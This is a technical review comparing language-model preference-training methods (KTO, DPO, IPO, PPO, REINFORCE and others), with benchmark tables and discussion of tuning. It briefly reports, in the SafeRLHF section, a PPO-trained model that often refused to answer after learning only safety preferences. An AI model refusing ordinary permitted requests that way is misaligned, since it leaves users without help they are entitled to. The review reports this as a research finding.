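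The sigmoid also determines which examples affect the policy most. An example's weight in the update is proportional to σ(β(r − z₀)) · (1 − σ(β(r − z₀))), which is largest when r equals z₀ and shrinks as r moves away in either direction. If β(r − z₀) is −4 for a response marked good, the policy is badly wrong about that response, yet the weight is only 7% of its maximum. DPO's weight instead approaches 1 when the policy is badly wrong about a pair. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider KTO's neglect of such examples a strength when many labels are mistaken, but acknowledge that KTO may also ignore difficult examples that are correctly labelled.

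The two weights compensate for unbalanced data. The paper recommends choosing them so that λ_D times the number of good responses is between 1 and 1.5 times λ_U times the number of bad ones. With 1,000 good responses and 10,000 bad ones, λ_U could be 1 and λ_D between 10 and 15. Good responses then count for at least as much as bad ones, the reverse of loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that benchmarks reward good answers more than they penalize bad ones, and that preventing toxic output may require the opposite setting. They also say that people almost certainly don't judge text the way they value gambles, so the psychology mainly inspired the loss.

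They also offer a theoretical argument for KTO. When labelers disagree about a pair, DPO's optimal policy can still favour the response that the minority prefers, while a KTO update with equal weights always shifts the odds towards the majority's choice. But DPO does this only if the reference model strongly favours the minority's choice, by more than 58 to 1 for a 60–40 split at β = 0.1, and the RLHF objective would then give the same policy. The argument also compares DPO's end point with the direction of KTO's updates. If KTO always moves towards the majority, it has no stopping point short of certainty, even for a 51–49 split, though its updates shrink as it gets closer. IPO was designed to remove a similar problem.

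### How KTO compared with DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and three Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion. They combined three public preference datasets and used the same data for KTO and DPO, but for KTO they split each pair into one good and one bad response. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the responses that would have served as SFT targets.

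| Models | Both methods after SFT | Both methods without SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 to 12 billion | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Llama, 7 billion | KTO competitive with DPO | KTO significantly better |
| Llama, 13 billion | KTO competitive with DPO | KTO better, but not significantly |
| Llama, 30 billion | KTO competitive with DPO | KTO significantly better |

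Up to 7 billion parameters, preference training of any kind added almost nothing to SFT, so a tie between methods at those sizes means little. KTO beat DPO most clearly when both skipped SFT, but the original DPO recipe starts from an SFT model. Without SFT, DPO made responses far longer, and the models rambled and invented whole conversations. KTO kept responses at about their old length, and the 13- and 30-billion-parameter Llama models did about as well with KTO alone as with SFT and KTO together. Being able to skip SFT is convenient, but it doesn't show that KTO makes a better model than DPO run after SFT.

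A second experiment used a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B and UltraFeedback, a set of AI-rated preference pairs. KTO scored 53.5% on the grade-school mathematics test GSM8K, compared with 40.0% for DPO and 39.0% for the SFT model. KTO also scored higher than DPO on a set of difficult reasoning tasks (52.6% to 44.1%), but lower on a multilingual question-answering test (31.2 points to 36.5).

Much of KTO's lead here comes from the shape of its loss. When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with its logarithm, the function DPO uses, GSM8K fell to 42.5% and the reasoning score to 43.2%, both close to DPO's results. Removing the reference point lowered the scores less, by about four points on each test.

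Human raters also favoured KTO. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on OpenAssistant conversations and asked raters to compare the models' answers with those in the dataset, with 214 comparisons per method. Raters preferred KTO's answers to the dataset's 72.9% of the time and DPO's 62.1% of the time, a significant difference. With GPT-4 as the judge, the win rates were 65.2% for KTO and 60.0% for DPO, and the difference was not significant.

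"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" tested KTO on unbalanced data by discarding up to 90% of the good responses before training the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, leaving one good response for every ten bad ones. With λ_D raised to 13.33, KTO still did at least as well as DPO trained on all the pairs. However, this was one of the sizes at which preference training hardly improved on SFT, so DPO was easy to match. A stronger test kept only one response per prompt in the OpenAssistant data, which removed every pair and 72% of the training data. KTO won 63.1% of comparisons, which is too close to DPO's 60.0% to show that KTO is better, but does show that KTO doesn't depend on pairs remaining in its training data.

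The paper also has a baseline labelled "PPO", a name that Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge is imprecise. It applies PPO's clipped objective to the fixed dataset, without sampling from the policy or using a reward model. Every chosen response gets a reward of +1 and every rejected one gets −1, and the baseline never updates the old policy against which PPO measures its steps. It matched DPO at every size except 30 billion parameters, which is evidence that crude rewards can work well. But the paper doesn't compare KTO with full online PPO, so its results bear on the dispute over RLHF only indirectly, through DPO.

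### Eight losses with the same tuning

A new loss usually comes with a comparison in which it beats DPO, but its developers have more reason to tune it than to tune its rivals. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) compared eight losses, training each from the same SFT model on the same fixed pairs. For most losses, they searched at least six values of β and three or four learning rates. The project took about 651 GPU-days.

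DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise losses, which depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. SimPO scores a response by its average log-probability per token and has no reference model, while ORPO uses the odds of producing the response. The other four, APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT, are pointwise. They separately raise the chosen response's score and lower the rejected one's, though Cal-DPO also includes a pairwise term.

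The table gives each loss's best result in four of the experiments. The models are from 2024, and the scores are useful only for comparing the losses with one another.

| Loss | Type | TL;DR win rate, Llama 3B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 8B | Mathematics, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 35.6% | 5.0% | 10.3% | 24.0% |
| DPO | pairwise | 91.2% | 11.4% | 26.8% | 32.8% |
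| IPO | pairwise | 91.4% | 11.2% | 28.2% | 32.3% |
| SimPO | pairwise | 91.6% | 10.6% | 27.7% | 31.5% |
| ORPO | pairwise | 90.2% | 10.7% | 28.3% | 32.8% |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 92.6% | 10.4% | 23.2% | 30.8% |
| NCA | pointwise | 91.8% | 10.3% | 23.2% | 30.8% |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 91.4% | 10.6% | 23.2% | 31.0% |
| ASFT | pointwise | 87.2% | 10.6% | 20.8% | 30.8% |

On TL;DR summarisation, models trained with seven of the eight losses scored within 2.4 points of one another. With 500 test posts, chance alone could produce gaps of that size. The task is also too easy to distinguish good methods, since nearly all the models beat the reference summaries nine times out of ten.

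With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general instructions, however, the pairwise losses averaged 5.1 points more than the pointwise ones on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and 4.9 points more on Arena-Hard. Gorbatovski and colleagues calculated how often a random division of the eight losses into two groups of four would produce a gap as large. There are 70 such divisions and the actual one had the largest gap, so p = 1/70, or 0.014. This is the lowest value the test can give, so it doesn't measure the size of the effect. It also doesn't measure how much a loss's score would change in a repeat run. Mistral 7B provides better support, because every pairwise loss again beat every pointwise one on both benchmarks. Qwen 14B showed the same pattern on mathematics problems, which need no judge.

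At 3 billion parameters, the pairwise losses had a small lead on Arena-Hard (p = 0.014), but their half-point lead on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 was not significant (p = 0.057), and the groups were level on MT-Bench. There was no clear difference between the losses on mathematics with Qwen 7B either.

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the pattern to how each kind of loss treats a prompt's average score. Adding the same amount to the scores of both responses changes a pointwise loss but not a pairwise one. Pointwise training therefore uses some of the model's capacity to adjust the overall level of the scores for each prompt, which doesn't help to rank the responses. In a simulation with tiny networks, the pairwise losses did better at an intermediate size, while the two kinds were hard to tell apart in the smallest networks and equal in the larger ones. The explanation is plausible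 but hard to refute, because it predicts a gap only on tasks of intermediate difficulty, and those tasks are identified mainly by the gap itself.

Tuning made a larger difference than the choice of loss. ASFT originally had no β. Adding one and tuning it raised ASFT's TL;DR win rate by 43.4 points, from far behind the other losses to just behind them. ORPO originally included SFT in the same training stage, and moving SFT into its own stage raised ORPO's AlpacaEval 2 score on the 8-billion-parameter model from 14.8% to 24.1%. A careless setup could therefore make any of these methods, including DPO, look much worse than the others.

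The tuned settings also help to explain why IPO and DPO performed about the same. IPO's best τ on the Llama models was between 0.001 and 0.005, which puts the target margin between 100 and 500 instead of 5. With the best settings at 8 billion parameters (τ = 0.001 for IPO and β = 0.003 for DPO), IPO's pull on a pair has fallen to 80% of its starting strength by the time h reaches 100, and DPO's to 85%. In a single pass over the data, the two losses may therefore do almost the same thing to most pairs, and IPO's protection against certainty may have little effect. A comparison of well-tuned DPO with PPO is thus a reasonable guide to how IPO would compare, at least when DPO and IPO both train on fixed pairs.

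### What the comparison implies for KTO

KTO is not among the eight losses, but APO-Zero is nearly the same loss. If r⁺ and r⁻ are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, the KTO loss for a pair with z₀ fixed at 0 and both weights at 1 is 1 − σ(βr⁺) + σ(βr⁻), which is the APO-Zero loss plus a constant. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that z₀ quickly approaches zero anyway when KTO follows SFT on the same good responses.

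Tuned APO-Zero scored 23.2% on AlpacaEval 2 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 26.8% for DPO. KTO might therefore trail a well-tuned DPO on paired preference data at this size. This inference is indirect because APO-Zero lacks KTO's reference point, which added a few points in KTO's own tests.

The two papers seem to conflict most directly on Mistral 7B. Both took a version fine-tuned on the UltraChat dialogues and trained it further on UltraFeedback. Ethayarajh and colleagues found KTO well ahead of DPO, while Gorbatovski and colleagues found every pairwise loss, including DPO, ahead of a loss nearly identical to KTO.

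Tuning is the most likely explanation. Ethayarajh and colleagues set β to 0.1 for DPO, whereas the best value in the later search was 0.005. Their DPO model raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate only from 6.4% to 7.8%, while every pairwise loss in the later experiments raised the uncorrected win rate from 3.6% to more than 18%. The judging setups differed, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. KTO's 12.5% in the original test was also low by comparison. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that KTO usually works best with a learning rate two to ten times DPO's, but they didn't use such a rate in most of their experiments. Neither method was near its best, so KTO's lead shows that it performed better with those default settings.

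Gorbatovski and colleagues also trained only on paired data, which KTO wasn't designed for. A developer with a log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks can't run DPO on it without collecting more judgements. Even if KTO scores a few points below DPO on paired data, it may be the better choice for that developer.

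## Direct comparisons of PPO and DPO

In 2024, two research groups each compared PPO and DPO by training the same language models with both methods, and both concluded that PPO was better. Xu and colleagues reported a modest lead for PPO in dialogue and a very large one in competitive programming. Ivison and colleagues found an average lead of less than a point across a broad set of benchmarks. Comparisons on newer or larger models have given mixed results, and in several the difference is too small to favor either method.

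### Dialogue

Xu and colleagues asked why DPO had the best results on academic benchmarks when the most successful products, such as ChatGPT and Claude, were trained with PPO. They argued on theoretical grounds that DPO's loss allows bad policies that PPO would avoid, and they suspected that academic researchers had been running PPO badly.

One study trained Llama 2 7B with PPO and with DPO on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dialogue data. GPT-4 then compared the two models' answers to 100 prompts, judging each pair in both orders. A verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. GPT-4 chose PPO's answer for 42 prompts and DPO's for 30, with 28 ties. Human judges, four to each pair, preferred PPO by 45% to 29%.

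Two equally good models could easily produce a split of 42 to 30 by chance (p ≈ 0.2). The human result is stronger, but it would also not be significant if it is based on 100 prompts (p ≈ 0.08). When GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the dataset's chosen responses, PPO and DPO did almost equally well, with 57 wins for PPO and 55 for DPO.

PPO had a clearer lead on a public reward model that Xu and colleagues did not use in training. Average scores were 0.532 for the SFT model, 0.611 for DPO and 0.718 for PPO. This measure may favour PPO, because PPO was trained to maximise scores from a different reward model and two reward models can make the same errors.

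The study also tested iterative DPO, a semi-online version of DPO. Before each round of training, a reward model labels new responses from the policy, and the latest model becomes the reference model. Iterative DPO scored 0.678 on the public reward model, closing nearly two-thirds of the gap between DPO and PPO. Human judges preferred PPO to iterative DPO by only 38% to 33%.

### Safety training

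The SafeRLHF dataset has more than 30,000 comparisons, with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Xu and colleagues merged the two labels into a single preference, preferring the more helpful response if both were safe and the safer one otherwise. They trained Llama 2 7B on these preferences and scored the results with the dataset's own evaluation models. Helpfulness in the table is relative to Beaver, a model that SafeRLHF's creators released.

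| Training | Helpfulness | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions (Alpaca) | −2.62 | 41.6% |
| DPO from that model | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| DPO after extra SFT on SafeRLHF's safe responses | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 2.46 | 80.8% |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | −2.86 | 95.8% |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | −2.96 | 99.9% |
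| PPO from the Alpaca model | 1.69 | 99.5% |
| PPO after the extra SFT | 4.47 | 99.6% |

DPO depended heavily on its starting model and its data. The Alpaca model rarely produced text like the SafeRLHF responses that DPO trained on. Extra SFT on the safe responses narrowed that mismatch and raised DPO's safety rate by 16 points. Dropping the pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised it by another 9. PPO reached a safety rate of 99.5% without either step.

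The paper's main comparison on SafeRLHF is uneven because it compares PPO trained on all the pairs with DPO trained on the most heavily filtered set. Every pair in that set has one safe and one unsafe response, so no response is preferred for being helpful. It is therefore unsurprising that DPO's answers were less helpful.

An appendix gives PPO's results on the filtered data. With pairs of two unsafe responses removed, PPO still led DPO on helpfulness (5.88 to 2.46) and safety (92.6% to 80.8%). On the most heavily filtered set, PPO did worse than DPO on both measures, with a helpfulness of −8.04 and a safety rate of 94.9%. Its reward model had learned only about safety, and the policy often refused to answer. The paper doesn't specify which SFT model these PPO runs started from, so it may differ from the one used for DPO. Still, PPO's advantage on SafeRLHF seems real when the data contain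 both helpfulness and safety labels, but it disappears otherwise.

### Competitive programming

PPO's largest wins came on two sets of programming problems, APPS and CodeContests. Test cases show whether a program is correct, so PPO needed no reward model. The reward was 10 if a program passed every test and 0 if it didn't.

Xu and colleagues trained three sizes of Code Llama on APPS. The table gives the percentages of introductory, interview-level and competition-level problems, in that order, that each model solved with at least one of five programs.

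| Model | SFT | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 30.0 / 7.8 / 2.8 | 20.9 / 3.4 / 1.3 | 29.4 / 7.6 / 2.4 |
| 13 billion | 33.7 / 8.7 / 3.6 | 33.0 / 8.0 / 2.8 | 36.4 / 11.5 / 4.6 |
| 34 billion | 38.6 / 10.1 / 3.9 | 34.2 / 9.3 / 3.7 | 44.4 / 18.0 / 9.1 |

PPO beat iterative DPO at all three model sizes, but it clearly improved on the SFT model only at the two larger ones. At 7 billion parameters, it scored slightly below SFT at every level of difficulty, despite the claim in the paper's abstract that PPO surpassed other methods "in all cases".

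The results on CodeContests are more extreme. For each problem, the 34-billion-parameter model wrote 1,000 programs, and Xu and colleagues used the problem's public tests to choose ten to submit to the hidden tests. The SFT model solved 15.2% of the test problems, the PPO model 22.4%, the iterative DPO model 3.2%, and the ordinary DPO model none. After one pass over the data, the ordinary DPO model was writing meaningless fragments of code.

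A drop from 15.2% to zero means that training broke the model, so the result is little guide to how well DPO does when it works. The training pairs may be largely responsible. For ordinary DPO on CodeContests, Xu and colleagues paired correct and incorrect programs that came with the dataset, so the policy learned from programs it hadn't written, while PPO learned from its own attempts.

For iterative DPO on APPS, Xu and colleagues sampled five programs per problem from the model and labelled them with the tests. For many problems none of the five was correct, so they used a solution from the dataset as the chosen response. That solution differs from the rejected program in style as well as correctness, so the policy can reduce the loss by moving away from its own way of writing code, without learning to solve the problem. PPO gives every failed program the same reward of zero and adds no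 outside solution. This difference could explain why iterative DPO did so badly at 7 billion parameters, where the model fails most often, but not why it lost more ground at 34 billion than at 13 billion.

The starting model mattered on code too. DPO solved an average of 0.24% of APPS problems when its reference was the 13-billion-parameter pre-trained model, and 12.8% when it was the SFT model. PPO's score changed only from 13.8% to 15.1%.

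These experiments are strong evidence that PPO is the safer choice when a program can check the answers and good preference pairs are hard to build. They are weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF, because their reward was almost perfect, while PPO in ordinary RLHF relies on a reward model with errors it can exploit. Lanchantin and colleagues later found that DPO with regularly refreshed responses did about as well as GRPO, so DPO's failure on code doesn't show that it can't learn from checkable rewards.

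### Three settings that PPO needed

An ordinary PPO run would have done worse than DPO on APPS. Using the 34-billion-parameter model, Xu and colleagues started PPO with a batch size of 64 and added three changes one at a time.

| Training | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% | 3.9% |
| Basic PPO | 18.0% | 1.1% |
| + advantage normalisation | 38.1% | 4.6% |
| + larger batches | 42.3% | 7.5% |
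| + moving reference model | 44.4% | 9.1% |

Advantage normalisation rescales the advantages in each batch to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. This stops a few unusually large values from dominating the update. Normalisation alone brought PPO back to about the level of SFT. Larger batches of 512 responses average out more noise, and on hard problems they are more likely to contain some correct programs.

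The moving reference model changes the objective. Its weights slowly follow the policy's, so the KL penalty discourages sudden changes but doesn't hold the policy near the SFT model. DPO's equivalence proof assumes a fixed reference model. The best PPO run was therefore less constrained to stay near the SFT model than ordinary DPO is. Iterative DPO loosens the constraint in a similar way by replacing its reference model after every round.

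These settings hardly mattered for dialogue. Basic PPO scored 0.706 on the public reward model, well above DPO's 0.611, and all three changes together raised PPO's score only to 0.718. A poor PPO baseline is therefore more likely to explain DPO's wins on hard reasoning tasks than its wins on chat.

### Whether DPO had a fair chance

Xu and colleagues put much more work into PPO than into DPO. On the programming tasks, they trained PPO for 16 epochs (passes over the data) and kept the checkpoint that did best on validation problems. They stopped DPO after one epoch because it was getting worse. For DPO's main results, they fixed β at 0.1 and the learning rate at 10⁻⁶ and tuned only the batch size.

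A separate test varied β for both methods. With the 13-billion-parameter model on APPS, DPO averaged between 12.0% and 12.6% across three values of β, and PPO did better than that at all four of its values, averaging between 13.0% and 15.1%.

The lowest value of β that Xu and colleagues tried for DPO was 0.05. Other groups searched more widely and settled on much lower values. Ivison and colleagues chose 0.01 after also testing 0.1 and 0.001, and Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best results on Llama and Mistral models with values of about 0.005 or less. DPO was therefore probably some way below its best in Xu and colleagues' experiments. Better tuning could plausibly have closed the small gap in dialogue, but it is much less likely to have raised the 3.2% on CodeContests to 22.4%.

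### The same labels at 13 billion parameters

Ivison and colleagues ran a more balanced comparison. They started both methods from Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and tuned each method's settings in pilot runs on two of the datasets. They tried three values of β and three learning rates for DPO, and four values of β, several batch sizes and up to three epochs for PPO. They trained DPO directly on each dataset. For PPO, they trained a reward model on the same labels and took the prompts from the same dataset. They cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs.

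The table shows the overall averages, with PPO ahead, and then PPO's score minus DPO's in the four categories where they differed most.

| Dataset | DPO | PPO | Coding | Reasoning | Safety | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +4.0 | 0.0 | +0.6 | −2.0 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | +0.5 | −1.0 | +12.1 | −2.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
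| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +6.6 | +5.4 | −0.7 | −8.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.8 | +1.1 | −0.1 | +2.2 |
| Mean | 57.7 | 58.4 | +2.9 | +1.3 | +2.3 | −2.5 |

PPO's average gain in safety over DPO comes entirely from Chatbot Arena, whose volunteers seem to have preferred more toxic answers. Training on their votes reduced the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. PPO therefore did less damage with bad data, but it didn't make models safer in general. On the other four datasets, its safety score averaged 0.2 points lower than DPO's.

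Ivison and colleagues report that PPO's overall lead of 0.7 points over DPO is statistically significant, and a paired test on the five averages gives p ≈ 0.04. Without the safety category, the lead falls to about 0.35 points and is no longer significant.

Most of the reasoning gain also comes from one dataset, Nectar. The coding gain is more convincing because PPO was ahead on all five datasets, and so is the loss in truthfulness, which appears on four of them. Ivison and colleagues noticed that PPO-trained models were much more likely to write out their reasoning when given a mathematics problem, even without an example to copy. They suggest that this explains the reasoning gain.

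The scores also vary between runs enough to affect the comparison. For the same PPO setup on UltraFeedback, Ivison and colleagues report an average of 62.2 in the main comparison and 61.7 in a test of batch sizes. If these are two runs of the same recipe, chance alone can shift a score by half a point, which is more than PPO's leads on HH-RLHF and Nectar.

Their PPO recipe also differed from the one Xu and colleagues recommended. They normalised advantages but kept the reference model fixed and used batches of 64. When they generated responses in batches of 512 to save time, the average fell by 0.6 points, apparently because later updates used slightly outdated responses. Large batches and a moving reference model may help on hard programming problems without being necessary elsewhere.

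### How much the data matter

Changing the dataset affected DPO's score much more than switching to PPO did. DPO's average ranged from 54.7 to 61.0 across the five datasets in the table, a difference of 6.3 points. Ivison and colleagues also trained DPO on 14 datasets at full size, with averages from 51.5 to 61.0. PPO led DPO by at most 1.2 points when both used the same data and the reward model was the same size as the policy.

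A developer with spare preference labels could also make up the difference by training DPO on more data of the same kind. DPO scored 57.8 on the larger StackExchange set of 500,000 pairs, 58.1 on all of HH-RLHF and 59.2 on all of Nectar, each higher than PPO's score on the smaller version of the same dataset. PPO might also have improved with more data, so these scores aren't a fair comparison of the two algorithms.

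*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical review, draws a similar lesson from these experiments. It contrasts an 8% improvement from better data with a 2.5% improvement from PPO, and suggests that the field may be working on the wrong variable. The two figures are the largest gains on different skills, so they aren't directly comparable, but the overall averages support the conclusion. The review also claims that DPO can match PPO when the preference data are good, which the results don't support. UltraFeedback produced the best models with both methods, and PPO's lead there was as large as on any other dataset.

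### PPO's extra responses and larger reward models

On UltraFeedback, PPO and DPO used the same preference labels but different training data. PPO also generated and scored one new response for each of the 60,908 prompts, while DPO trained only on the stored pairs, going through them three times. The comparison may therefore mix the effect of the algorithm with the effect of the extra responses.

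That is a good objection to the claim that PPO's loss is better than DPO's, but a weaker one to PPO as a method, because generating responses is part of PPO and requires no new labels. In Xu and colleagues' dialogue experiments, iterative DPO also trained on new responses and closed much of the gap with PPO, which suggests that the extra responses matter.

PPO can also use a reward model larger than the policy. When Ivison and colleagues replaced the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one, the average on UltraFeedback rose from 62.2 to 62.8, which put PPO 1.8 points ahead of DPO. Most of the gain came from the mathematics test GSM8K, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. With prompts taken from GSM8K's own training set, PPO reached 62%, compared with 46% for the SFT model. PPO could use those prompts without the labelled preference pairs that DPO would have needed.

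Better reward models did not reliably produce better policies. A reward model trained on a mixture of six datasets scored 79.8 on RewardBench, which tests how well reward models pick the better response, while one trained only on UltraFeedback scored 61.0. But the policy trained with the mixture model was slightly worse than the one trained with the UltraFeedback model, averaging 61.6.

PPO's advantage also looks larger when the judge resembles the reward model. PPO led DPO by an average of 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 is the judge, and the UltraFeedback reward model was trained on GPT-4's preferences. When Ivison and colleagues weakened the KL penalty, the AlpacaEval score kept rising while GSM8K accuracy fell. Longer training had a similar effect. Over-optimisation could therefore raise PPO's score in a comparison that relies only on such a judge.

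### The Llama 3 results

Ivison and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with Llama 3 8B. They write that DPO did better than PPO, but their results table shows the opposite. The SFT model averaged 61.3, DPO 64.1, PPO with an 8-billion-parameter reward model 64.9, and PPO with a 70-billion-parameter reward model 65.8. The written claim is probably a mistake, because the same sentence says the result follows the trend of the earlier experiments, in which PPO was ahead.

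With the smaller reward model, PPO led DPO by 0.8 points, almost entirely because it was 5.6 points ahead on instruction following. It was 1.8 points behind on truthfulness. With the larger reward model, PPO was also ahead on truthfulness, and it led by 4.6 points on reasoning.

Another PPO run on Llama 3 failed. It used the large reward model and added unlabelled mathematics and coding prompts to the usual ones, a change that had lowered performance by only 0.4 points at 13 billion parameters. This time the average fell to 58.9, below the SFT model, and the reasoning score dropped from 60.8 to 40.6. Ivison and colleagues had reused the settings from the older model and do not explain the failure. PPO had both the best and the worst result in this set of runs, so a team that can do only one training run might reasonably prefer DPO.

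### Comparisons at 70 billion parameters

Two NVIDIA papers compared the methods on larger models. *HelpSteer2* (2024) introduced a dataset of about 10,000 response pairs with human ratings and used it to train Llama 3 70B. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) added direct preferences between the responses and started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which had already been through preference training. AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled. The DPO row in the second group is for a variant that gives strong preferences more weight.

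| Model | Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | SFT | 7.96 | 32.9% | 39.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | DPO | 8.04 | 30.7% | 41.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | Iterative DPO | 8.09 | 29.2% | 42.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | PPO | 8.13 | 33.2% | 39.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Starting model | 8.22 | 38.1% | 55.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | DPO | 8.74 | 41.0% | 52.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | PPO | 8.74 | 43.8% | 58.6 |
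| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | REINFORCE | 8.98 | 57.6% | 85.0 |

The earlier comparison has no clear winner. PPO scored higher than DPO on MT-Bench. It also scored higher on AlpacaEval 2, while DPO scored higher on Arena-Hard, but both of those gaps are within the margin of error. The researchers searched over learning rates and KL penalties for both methods, so poor tuning of either one is unlikely to explain the results.

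The one large difference was on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. DPO raised accuracy from 60.3% to 63.2%, while PPO lowered it to 56.3%. *HelpSteer2* suggests that the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions, so the policy got worse at answering them. Ivison and colleagues scored TruthfulQA on written answers instead, and PPO still trailed DPO on four of their five datasets, all but UltraFeedback. Lower truthfulness than DPO is one of the more consistent findings about PPO.

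In the later comparison, PPO beat all three variants of DPO by more than five points on Arena-Hard, tied with the best of them on MT-Bench, and led slightly on AlpacaEval 2, though that lead could be noise. All three variants scored slightly below the starting model on Arena-Hard. But PPO had two advantages. Its reward model was trained on both the older helpfulness ratings and the new preferences, while DPO used only the new preferences. PPO also ran for two rounds, and the second round used the best checkpoint from the first as both its starting point and its reference model.

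The gap between PPO and DPO is small compared with REINFORCE's lead over PPO. With the same reward model as PPO and four responses per prompt, REINFORCE scored 85.0 on Arena-Hard, 26 points more than PPO. Longer answers may explain some of that lead, since REINFORCE's answers on MT-Bench were about 20% longer than PPO's and the Arena-Hard scores were not corrected for length. But REINFORCE also led by nearly 14 points on AlpacaEval 2, where the scores were corrected for length. *HelpSteer2-Preference* suggests that PPO's value network made its training less stable.

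If this is right, a tie between DPO and PPO would not show that DPO matches the best reinforcement learning can do with a reward model. NVIDIA's next paper in the series, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), cited the result to justify using a REINFORCE-style method and did not run PPO or DPO again.

### Tülu 3

The Allen Institute for AI, where several members of Ivison's team worked, compared the methods again while developing Tülu 3, a family of open models released in November 2024. This time it found no advantage for PPO.

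An early test used UltraFeedback and an SFT model with an average benchmark score of 55.7. Each row gives one method's result over all the settings tried.

| Training | Runs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 55.7 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 and 55.5 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 and 52.9 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 6 | 46.8 to 57.3 |

Neither PPO nor ordinary DPO improved on the SFT model. The best result came from length-normalised DPO, which divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens so that long responses don't get larger implicit rewards just for being long. But length-normalised DPO had six attempts and PPO had two, and the PPO settings came from the experiments on Llama 2. Changing β from 0.0325 to 0.05 raised PPO's score by one point, which is more than the difference between PPO and ordinary DPO.

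Training Tülu 2 on UltraFeedback produced a gain of 4.2 points with DPO and 5.4 with PPO. UltraFeedback's responses come from models from 2023 or earlier, so a stronger starting model probably has less to learn from them. The same dataset can therefore show a clear difference between the methods on one generation of models and almost none on the next.

The team ran a more careful comparison later in the project. They trained a reward model on one of their newer preference mixtures, gave PPO the same prompts as DPO, and tried several values of β and warm-up schedules. PPO's average score was slightly below DPO's. They had trained the reward model only once, without tuning it, and acknowledged that more work could have raised PPO's score. This is good evidence that DPO can match PPO when neither gets extensive tuning, but it doesn't show which would score higher if both did.

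### Comparisons from 2026

In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) compared PPO, DPO and KTO on three newer models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They mainly studied how training changes a model's internal representations, but they also scored the models on MT-Bench, with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge.

| Model | Starting model | PPO | DPO | KTO |
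|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 4.84 | 4.94 | 4.70 | 4.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.33 | 6.23 | 6.45 | 6.31 |
| Qwen3 4B | 7.35 | 7.37 | 7.39 | 7.28 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on one model, lower on another and the same on the third. KTO scored slightly lower than PPO on two models and slightly higher on one. These differences are probably noise, because none of the three methods changed a starting model's score by more than 0.14 points on a ten-point scale, and each score is an average over only 80 answers.

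The experiment was also a weak test of what the methods can do. The starting models had already been instruction-tuned, and Sinha and colleagues trained only small adapters added to the networks. They also used different versions of UltraFeedback for different methods. The result is consistent with the methods being interchangeable, but it would look much the same if none of them had any effect on the models.

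Model size may also affect the ranking. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes on grade-school mathematics. The results don't include PPO, but they show that such rankings can change with model size. At 1.5 billion parameters, DPO solved 49.1% of the test problems, behind KTO (51.2%) and IPO (52.2%). At 7 billion, DPO (83.9%) was ahead of both IPO (81.4%) and KTO (80.2%). SimPO rose from 38.7%, below all three, to 85.8%, the highest score. The larger models used adapters and most of their scores come from single runs, so the exact order is uncertain. Even so, PPO's small lead on the 13-billion-parameter models of 2024 is a poor basis for predicting which method would do better at another size.

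## Whether fresh samples explain the gap

PPO's lead in the 2024 comparisons could come from its freshly generated responses rather than from reinforcement learning itself. Researchers have tested this by keeping the loss the same and changing only the source of the responses. Training on fresh responses usually gives better results, sometimes by a wide margin, but few of these tests include PPO itself. It is also unclear why fresh responses help, since they usually come without new human judgements.

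### One loss with two sources of responses

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used the IPO loss, which works on pairs of responses from any source. The offline version used pairs from a fixed dataset. In the online version, the current policy generated two responses to each prompt, and a preference model was used to select the preferred one. A preference model resembles a reward model, but it takes both responses as input together and predicts which one a person would prefer.

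The preference model learned from the same pairs as the offline policy, so the online version had no extra information about what people like. Its advantage is therefore less obvious than it would be in a game, where each new attempt gets a true score. Here the score is only a prediction based on the old labels, and errors in that prediction could cancel any benefit.

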